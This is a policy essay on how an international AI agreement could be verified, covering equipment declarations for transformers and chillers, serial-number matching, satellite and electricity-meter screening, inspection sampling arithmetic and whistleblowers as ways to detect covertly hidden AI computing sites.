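Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, started buying early. The United States first restricted Huawei's purchases in May 2019, and by the end of that year the company's inventories had grown by 73% to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion). A new rule in May 2020 barred foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a license, but it allowed 120 days for chips already in production. Taiwan's finance ministry linked the rise in exports that summer partly to Huawei's rush orders. The August figures came out about a week before the deadline, when most of the chips had probably shipped. They also covered all of Taiwan's exports, so they could not show how many chips Huawei had. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Huawei's stock of its own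 advanced phone chips lasted until the third quarter of 2022.

The figures for chipmaking tools were more specific. China publishes monthly imports by product and country, so analysts could see the increase before the Dutch rule took effect. The increase continued afterwards because the Dutch government let the manufacturer ASML ship some restricted machines until the end of the year. In November 2023, China imported about $760 million of Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. Its imports of chipmaking equipment totaled almost $40 billion in 2023 and a record of nearly $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024.

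Even these detailed figures did not show why China was buying. ASML said that many of its 2023 deliveries were for orders placed in 2022 or earlier, which it could not fill until other customers postponed theirs. Chinese firms were also building factories for older types of chip that the controls did not cover. Fear of tighter controls probably explained much of the buying, but import totals could not show how much.

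Stockpiling can delay a rule's effects, as it did with refrigerants in the EU. The EU set a falling annual quota on HFCs, gases used in chillers and air conditioners, because they warm the climate. Importers filled their warehouses in the last year without a limit, and prices did not rise sharply until 2017. Outsiders learned how much stocks had grown mainly from annual company reports, which the European Environment Agency published almost a year after the quota began.

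Chips and gases can arrive within weeks or months, but many transformers take one to three years. A rush to buy transformers would therefore appear in manufacturers' order books long before it appeared in customs data. By the time imports rose, it would be too late for monitors to ask about the orders during negotiations.

A cut-off at signature would be the easiest to defend legally, but also the easiest to exploit. The start of formal talks would be better, but governments and well-connected companies would know about the talks in advance. January 1, 2022 is a stronger choice because few buyers would have been preparing for an AI agreement before the release of ChatGPT and the first broad U.S. controls on AI chips, both of which came late that year.

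Companies could object that they had no duty to keep these records for an AI agreement. That would be a serious objection to a rule that punished old purchases, but it is weaker against a declaration, where owners would only have to say what they bought. Missing records are a more practical problem. U.S. importers generally have to keep customs documents for five years, so in January 2027 they can start discarding records from January 2022. China requires companies to keep many accounting records for 30 years. Governments that want the option of a 2022 cut-off could order companies to preserve the records now, without waiting for a treaty.

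An even earlier date would cover more equipment, but the records would be worse. Owners would still have to include older units in the inventory, but inspectors would have no shipment list to check them against.

### Spares, orders and resold units

If the declaration left out spares, a country could describe any stockpile as spares, but a limit on their number could leave a utility without enough replacements after a hurricane. The declaration could instead follow the Iran nuclear deal, which let Iran keep surplus centrifuges in monitored storage and use them only to replace damaged or failed ones. The IAEA reported in November 2016 that Iran had withdrawn 48 for this purpose, just under 1% of the number installed at its Natanz enrichment plant.

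Utilities could declare their spares in the same way but would not need permission to use them. They might have three days to report moving a large transformer and could report moving smaller ones once a month. Each report would name both the failed unit and its replacement, so that inspectors could ask what had happened to the failed unit. If a supplier stores equipment for a customer, both the supplier and the customer should report it.

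Orders are harder to handle because declaring them would reveal companies' plans, and buyers often cancel or change them. But including them would cover equipment delivered later. Manufacturers could report orders confidentially, listing the buyer, capacity and expected delivery date. A unit would join the main inventory when it passed its factory test. For reserved factory slots with no final design, the manufacturer could report the total capacity per year and any transfer of the slot to another buyer.

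A sold unit should stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirms that it has arrived, which gives the seller a reason to make sure the buyer reports it. Scrapping needs similar proof, because an owner could easily explain a missing transformer by falsely claiming it was scrapped. The owner could hand over the serial plate and a receipt from the scrap dealer, who normally weighs the copper and steel. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken AI chips to certify their destruction. Transformer owners would need less encouragement than chip owners to scrap their equipment properly, because transformers contain enough valuable metal.

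### Who reports

Owners know where their equipment is, but an owner with a hidden site would leave that site's equipment out of the declaration. Manufacturers know what they shipped and to whom, though often not where it is now. If both have to report, a unit the owner left out can still appear on the manufacturer's list.

UN inspectors used this kind of comparison in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraq from having chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. A monitoring plan that October required Iraq to declare civilian sites and equipment that could help it make such weapons, and to update the information twice a year. Iraq refused to accept the plan until November 1993. Inspectors then visited hundreds of sites to establish a baseline, tagged important machines and installed cameras.

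Inspectors had their greatest success with suppliers' records. These showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, mostly in 1988, though its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. By early 1995 Iraq had failed to account for about 17 tonnes. It said that much of the material had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The inspectors were able to show that the declaration was wrong without finding the missing material.

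In March 1996 the Security Council added a requirement that both Iraq and the exporting country notify the inspectors about sales of listed goods to Iraq. Inspectors could then check the goods at their destination. This made it risky for Iraq to hide a legal purchase, but it was less useful against smugglers, who reported nothing. In November 1995, Jordan had intercepted Russian missile guidance parts on their way to Iraq, and divers working for the inspectors later recovered more from the Tigris.

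Monitoring ended when the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British airstrikes. They returned in late 2002, but left again before the invasion of March 2003. Looters and scrap dealers then emptied many of the sites. In 2004, UN inspectors found engines from monitored missiles in scrapyards in Jordan and the Netherlands, along with some tagged equipment in Jordan. The tags helped the inspectors recognize the equipment, but had not prevented its removal.

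Iraq imported most of its advanced equipment, so foreign suppliers had independent records. A country that makes its own transformers, as China does, could control both the manufacturer's report and the owner's. Inspectors could compare a factory's shipments with its high-voltage test logs and its purchases of core steel and bushings. A government might falsify all of these records, but more people would have to keep the secret.

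Utilities could provide another check by reporting customers with large connections. They would need to know only the capacity they supplied, not what was inside the building.

### Matching serial numbers

To compare the reports, analysts would start with every unit shipped since the cut-off date and remove those they could account for:

remainder = shipped − declared by other owners − in utility service − exported − scrapped − in dealers' stock

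Suppose that manufacturers and importers report 10,020 distribution transformers of 1 to 5 MVA in one country since January 2022. The numbers are invented.

| | Units |
|---|---|
| Shipped since January 2022 | 10,020 |
| Matched to declarations by data centers, factories and other owners | −3,100 |
| Matched to utility records | −5,600 |
| Exported | −500 |
| Scrapped | −100 |
| In dealers' and manufacturers' stock | −200 |
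| Remainder | 520 |

At an average of 2.5 MVA each, the remainder could supply 1,300 MVA, enough for about 38 sites with 20,000 H100s. But suppose that only 20 of the 520 are at a hidden site, and the other 500 have ordinary owners whose records are missing. If q is the share of ordinary units with a usable record, then

remainder = hidden units + (1 − q) × ordinary units

With 10,000 ordinary units and 20 hidden ones, the result depends heavily on q:

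| Ordinary units with usable records | Remainder | Share of the remainder that is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,020 | 2% |
| 95% | 520 | 4% |
| 99% | 120 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 67% |

If clerks mistype one character in 500, about 2% of ten-character serial numbers will contain an error, which adds 200 units to the remainder. Software can match nearly identical numbers, but it might then link a hidden transformer to another unit's record. Including the manufacturer, year and rating in each entry would reduce that risk.

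Analysts could look first for clusters among the unmatched units. Twenty that one company bought within a few months would deserve attention before the rest, because a utility's missing records would probably be spread over several years and many towns.

A small remainder could also be misleading, because a party might list hidden transformers as being in utility service. Inspectors would therefore have to check some of the matched units too. If they asked to see a random 5% of all shipped transformers, they would have a 64% chance of choosing at least one of the 20 hidden units. A 10% sample would raise the chance to 88% but require about 1,000 checks. Owners of ordinary units could answer many of these with a dated photograph and a location, leaving inspectors to visit the doubtful cases.

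The method works better for large power transformers. If a country had received 500 ordinary units and two hidden ones, and 99% of the ordinary units had good records, only the two hidden units and five ordinary ones would remain, and inspectors could trace all seven.

Scher and colleagues propose searching past chip sales records in a similar way. National authorities would compare the records with the clusters that owners declared. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales data instead of receiving all of it. Scher and colleagues think even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

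Chips are easier to match than transformers in one respect, since utilities don't buy them by the thousand. Anyone with a large unregistered cluster would be breaking the rules, whereas the owner of an unmatched transformer may just have poor records. But chips are small enough to smuggle. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 5 to 50 sites with 20,000 chips each. The two searches would be most useful together, because a company with both unmatched chips and unmatched transformers would be a much stronger lead than a company with only one of them.

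### Trade secrets and the security of the grid

Competitors could use a full inventory to estimate how fast a company was expanding, and suppliers could see who else it bought from. For a utility, the greater danger is an attack, because a list of large transformers and available spares would show which substations would be hardest to repair.

Harack and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the information that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure. States have accepted this risk before. Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Grid data may be more awkward to share because private companies own much of it and criminals as well as governments could use it.

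At a minimum, the declaration needs confidentiality rules. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and the Iran deal called on the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and technological secrets. The declaration can also leave out information that inspectors don't need, such as wiring diagrams, prices and the software versions of protective relays. It could list spares by region and give the exact address only when an inspector has a reason to ask for it.

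A party could use cryptography to commit to a detailed list without handing it over. The party would add a random number to each entry and run the result through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. The party would give inspectors only the codes. If inspectors later found a transformer, the party would have to produce the original entry and its random number, and inspectors could check that the two together produce one of the codes on file. The random number would stop inspectors from guessing entries and testing them against the codes. Researchers at Princeton University proposed a similar system for nuclear declarations in 2019.

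A list of codes would stop a party from adding a transformer after inspectors had found it. But the list has no totals and can't be matched with shipments, so it would suit utilities' equipment and military sites better than data centers. A party could give inspectors open records for data centers, codes for grid equipment, and a regional total for each type of transformer.

### Whether the burden is worth it

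The strongest objection to an equipment declaration is that thousands of ordinary owners would do the work while a careful violator avoided the list. The direct costs seem manageable. If a country has 100,000 listed units and owners spend an hour on each, at $100 an hour, the work would cost them $10 million. A national office of 50 people might cost another $10 million a year, and 2,000 visits at $2,000 each would cost $4 million. The first-year total would be $24 million, or 4% of the price of the chips for one site with 20,000 H100s. Utilities with poor records could spend much more than an hour per unit, but even five times the total would be small compared with what the AI industry spends on a single large data center.

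The IAEA's yearly cost of monitoring the Iran deal and applying the Additional Protocol had risen to €10.4 million by 2025. In rough calculations for AI chips, Baker found that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as, or less than, the nuclear inspections states already accept. Those calculations did not include transformers in factories and utilities, so they support a declaration for data centers better than one for the whole grid.

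Delaying equipment could do more harm than requiring owners to declare it. In the 1990s, members of the Security Council could block civilian exports to Iraq if they thought the goods might have military uses. By 2002 they were holding up contracts worth about $5 billion, including equipment for electricity and water. An AI agreement should therefore require owners to report transformers, but not to wait for permission to buy or install them.

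A declared equipment list would do little to catch a site with 1,000 H100s, or a steel plant that declared its transformers correctly and then used them to power chips. It would be most useful against a party equipping a large new site with transformers bought since 2022, especially imported ones. That benefit is too narrow to justify registering every chiller and distribution transformer in a country. It probably does justify listing large power transformers, stored equipment, and everything at sites above 5 MVA, because these lists are much shorter and a large hidden site could do the most damage.

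Parties could also introduce the declaration in stages. Scher and colleagues would bring chip clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days, those above 100 within 100 days, and the smallest covered clusters over two years. For H100s, the first three sizes correspond to about 17, 1.7 and 0.17 MVA. An equipment declaration could start with sites above 17 MVA and large transformers in storage, add sites above 5 MVA within 100 days, and stop there unless early results justified a lower limit. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones, so if governments would refuse a complete list, a short one would still be a good start.

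## Finding equipment that was left out of the declaration

The owner of a stored transformer has to take it to a building, connect it to a power supply, install cooling and bring in chips before an AI project can use it. Each step leaves evidence that did not exist while the transformer was in storage.

| Step | Possible evidence | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving heavy equipment | Transport permits, crane hire | Haulage companies, road authorities |
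| Installing it | Foundations, cable trenches, test reports | Electricians, building inspectors, satellite analysts |
| Connecting the power | A connection request, a new meter | The utility |
| Adding cooling | New orders, machines on the roof, noise | Suppliers, neighbors, satellite analysts |
| Bringing in chips | Sales records, a fast network connection | Chip sellers, internet providers |
| Running the chips | A load that barely changes between day and night | The utility, repair staff |

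A party that uses a half-empty data center or a former cryptocurrency mine can skip most of the first three steps, but it still needs the chips.

### Starting with the chips

Several researchers, including Scher and Thiergart, would track chips first. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that few companies could supply a violator. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and in the worst case governments could stop production. If this worked, inspectors would only have to find chips that already existed when the agreement began.

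Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. There seems to be no newer count by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each were equivalent to an H100, that would be enough for 50 sites of 20,000 chips.

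Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. At the time of that count, Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Its list has since grown to cover an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it concentrates on large sites that nobody is trying hard to hide.

Smuggling makes the count less reliable. Researchers at the American think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States bars companies from selling to China. Listings for complete servers that gave a stock figure advertised about 1,200 chips each on average. Some sellers may have exaggerated or advertised the same stock twice, but one genuine listing of that size could equip a 1,000-chip site.

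Manufacturers' records can also list the wrong buyer. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the center of a chip) from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after American plans to restrict it leaked nearly six months before the rules took effect in December 2024. A chip register would miss such stockpiled parts unless it also covered dies and memory.

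### What equipment records add

A hidden project needs both chips and power, so whichever is scarcer limits it:

hidden computing = the smaller of (hidden chips) and (chips that the available equipment can power)

A party that hid 20,000 H100s but had only 10 MVA of transformers for them could run about 5,900 of the chips until it found more power. This limit will rarely stop a state, because it can use the electrical equipment already in mines, factories and ordinary data centers. Equipment records are therefore a poor way to estimate how much computing a party has hidden, but they can still help inspectors decide where to look.

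Transformer delivery records are most useful if the party also hid its chips before the agreement. A smuggler can carry chips in ordinary boxes (some of the sellers CNAS describes labeled theirs as tea or toys), but a 40 MVA transformer is too large to move that way. The delivery record for a large transformer usually gives a physical address, while a chip invoice may give only a shell company's office. If the party replaced its hidden chips after four years, the same transformers would probably still be in place, and the people who installed them would probably still be around.

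Equipment records become stronger evidence when investigators combine them with other records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, proposes an approach similar to that of anti-money-laundering teams, who piece together many small traces. The post mentions that its author's acquaintances in Ukraine built a tool for searching the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. The approach is untested as a way to find hidden sites, but an address with several unmatched transformers, a new fiber connection and no obvious business would be a good place to start.

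### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the researcher Joshua Clymer built and tested a program that tries to tell data centers from other buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This fits how cooling equipment changes with size, since large cooling plants look unusual on a small building and air-cooled chillers don't. A site with 20,000 H100s, at 32 MW, is well inside the range where the classifier worked, while one with 1,000 H100s, at 1.6 MW, is well outside it. Four misses are too few to show what would happen at 5 or 8 MW, and intelligence agencies may do better than this classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one public analysis.

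A national search would also produce false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would give analysts about 5,900 buildings to check by other means.

Clymer's test also provides little evidence about a party that disguises its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if the owner actively conceals them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this range as very uncertain.

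A government can use satellites without the other side's permission. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace. Satellite images can also be used to check what companies and local officials publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends images as one method among several.

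### What electricity records can find

Parshall asks whether American utilities could find much smaller sites, with as few as 16 H100s. A site that size draws about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 homes.

The easiest case is a site with its own meter. Most businesses use far more power during the day than at night, but a training site runs around the clock. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

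load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, and a training site's is close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would need to look more closely at about 3,700. The sample came mostly from universities and public buildings, so the real number could be quite different.

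Utilities already search for hidden loads, mainly to catch thieves and unauthorized cryptocurrency miners. Court filings suggest that Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of homes that used as little as 3.8 kW on average, to help find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at perhaps 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the power flowing through about 9,000 points on its grid with the total recorded by customers' meters downstream. Theft fell by more than 80%, although much of the drop came before the comparison was working.

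That comparison finds only electricity that nobody has paid for. An AI site that paid its bills would add the same amount to both sides of the calculation, so the utility would see no gap. Someone would have to ask the utility to look for unusual customers as well as missing power.

A more careful party would put its chips behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed if the host's average load were at least five times the extra load. A 32 MW site would need a host among the fifty or so American industrial sites that average 150 MW or more. About half of them generate their own power, so a utility's bills would not show all their consumption. But those sites report their generation every month, and a cut in production large enough to free 32 MW would probably appear in industry statistics.

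Faster measurements might reveal training directly. The chips in a cluster compute together and then slow down to exchange data, so their power use pulses regularly, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall studied. Parshall added recordings of this power use to real grid measurements. When a 16-chip site drew its power from one of the grid's three phases (the separate wires of a normal supply line), a detector found the pulse in every hour at a building's main meter. When the load was spread evenly over all three phases, as it normally would be at a larger site, the detector usually couldn't distinguish the pulse from the background.

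False alarms are the other obstacle. If each of America's roughly 200,000 feeders produced one a day, utilities would have to check about 6 million a month. The method is therefore better suited to checking a building that inspectors already suspect than to searching the whole country.

### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

If screening can't identify the host, inspectors can visit possible hosts at random. As with false figures at declared sites, their chance of finding at least one hidden site is about

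1 − (1 − n/N)^m

where n is the number of inspections, N is the number of possible hosts and m is the number of hidden sites.

Parshall works through the case of a training run of 10²⁶ operations that a party completes within two years, using 131 sites of 16 H100s each. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask one of them. With 2,649 inspections a year, n is 5,298 over the two years, and the chance of finding at least one site is

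1 − (1 − 5,298/235,000)^131 = about 95%

For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, does about 30,000 inspections a year. On average, inspectors would find about three of the 131 sites this way, but finding one would be enough to prove a violation, and that site's staff and records could lead inspectors to others.

The next table gives the number of inspections for other ways of dividing a project. Most of these numbers are Parshall's. The host counts for sites of 128 to 2,048 chips are calculated backward from Parshall's results, and the last row applies the same formula to the fifty large industrial sites.

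| Training run | H100s per site | Hidden sites | Possible hosts | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 16 | 131 | 235,000 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 128 | 18 | 21,000 | 1,627 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 1,024 | 3 | 1,700 | 538 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2,048 | 1 | 690 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 2,048 | 12 | 690 | 77 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 20,000 | 1 | 50 | 24 |

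A party can't make itself much safer from detection by splitting a large run across smaller sites. More places could host a smaller site, but the party would need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one.

Small runs are much harder to catch. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 13 sites of 16 chips, and the number of inspections required rises to about 24,000 a year. At 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, two such sites would be enough, and the formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year. Equipment records would not help find these sites, because a 26 kW site needs no unusual electrical equipment.

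These numbers assume that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are and always recognize one when they visit it. If they didn't know the size, the first case would need 6,748 inspections a year instead of 2,649. If they knew the size but recognized a hidden site only half the time, the 2,649 would double. It would double again, to about 10,000 a year, if utilities also had only a crude screen based on monthly bills, because some hosts that the screen should have caught would go back into the pool.

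Equipment records could reduce the number of inspections needed by shortening the list of possible hosts. Finding a single site with 1,024 H100s among 1,700 possible hosts would take about 810 inspections a year. If records of unmatched transformers and chillers narrowed the list to 170 buildings, about 81 inspections a year would be enough. But if the site used old equipment and was not on the shorter list, inspectors could visit all 170 buildings without finding it.

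### Why these numbers don't apply everywhere

Parshall's estimates are for the United States, and they assume that nobody has falsified the meter readings. This assumption is reasonable if a private company is hiding a site from its own government. But a government hiding its own site could order the utility to change the readings, or keep inspectors away from the building. There seems to be no equivalent estimate for an uncooperative state, or for China in particular.

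The method also covers only power from the grid. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in a utility's records, although it would need fuel and hard-to-get turbines. Parshall leaves data centers and cryptocurrency mines out of the possible hosts, assuming their owners have already declared them. The calculation would therefore miss an understated load at a declared data center, or a mine left off the list.

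Governments can miss a lot of the hidden equipment they are looking for, as cryptocurrency mining shows. After China's 2021 crackdown, data from the pools in which miners combine their work suggested that almost no Bitcoin mining remained there in August. In September the Chinese share was back at 22.3% of the world total, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of widespread underground mining. Iran's state grid company said the authorities had seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, but one of its officials estimated that about 700,000 were still running. If both figures are right, Iran had found only about a quarter of the machines.

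Some of the methods that worked for finding cryptocurrency miners would not work for AI sites. Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu watched for traffic to mining pools and found 4,502 internet addresses used for mining. A hidden AI site doesn't have to contact any such public service.

### People who know about the site

In most of these cases it is unclear whether data or people provided the first clue. Britain is an exception. In 2013, five electricity suppliers there got only 8% of their theft leads from data analysis, compared with 47% from meter readers and meter operators and 24% from tip-offs, the police and similar sources. In the Russian city of Makhachkala, police and utility staff found 620 mining machines in an underground garage because residents of the apartments above complained about voltage surges.

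An AI site also needs workers. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 chips needs a hands-on repair about once a year, so 131 such clusters would keep one or two technicians busy full-time, in addition to the electricians and internet installers who set them up. A larger site would have its own staff, and probably contractors for the transformers and cooling.

Many of the people who supplied or installed the equipment would not know that the site was illegal. An electrician who connected 20 large transformers to one building would know roughly how much power it could use, but might believe it was a factory. Inspectors could therefore learn a good deal by interviewing people who had nothing to hide. They could ask transformer technicians, crane operators and chiller suppliers about their largest recent jobs, then compare the answers with the declaration. People may also remember work from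 before the cut-off date, for which companies no longer have records.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. The sampling arithmetic applies here too. If each person who knows about a site independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported that year, while one known to 20 has an 18% chance. In practice, people do not decide independently, and in a state that punishes informers severely, almost nobody may talk. Small sites are again harder to detect, because fewer people work on them.

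### Whether anyone would find a covert project

The most detailed public estimate of how much AI computing China could hide comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development. The supplement considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips one year before the deal, while the United States carries out its side of the monitoring competently. It gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing that China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

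Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In this account, governments would find about 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips would be about 5% of the total, but they worked from public information, while in the scenario both governments have access to company records and auditors are sent to chip factories.

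A small share can still be a large amount of computing. The group's median estimate is a hidden stock of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it later. Even with chips as efficient as the GB200, that stock would need about 1,300 MW, equivalent to 34 large power transformers of 40 MVA each. Chips available in 2029 would need less power, but a few ordinary-looking orders would still fall far short of supplying the project. Its builders would have to take over a lot of existing capacity or buy a lot of equipment, so equipment records would be much more useful for finding it than for finding a single site with 1,000 H100s.

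The forecasters who wrote the scenario think other governments would very likely detect a project of that size eventually, though they are less sure of this without better technology, such as reliable lie detectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. Inspectors would then have years to find the site. All these figures are judgments about a deal that does not exist, and the forecasters say they disagreed among themselves and remain very uncertain.

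Even a good chance of detection may not deter a party that expects a great deal from cheating. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, that a rational party will cheat if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government valued success at nine times the penalty for being caught, it would go ahead at any chance of detection below 90%. The 95% target in Parshall's calculations would deter that government, but not one that valued success at 20 times the penalty, unless the other parties increased the penalty.
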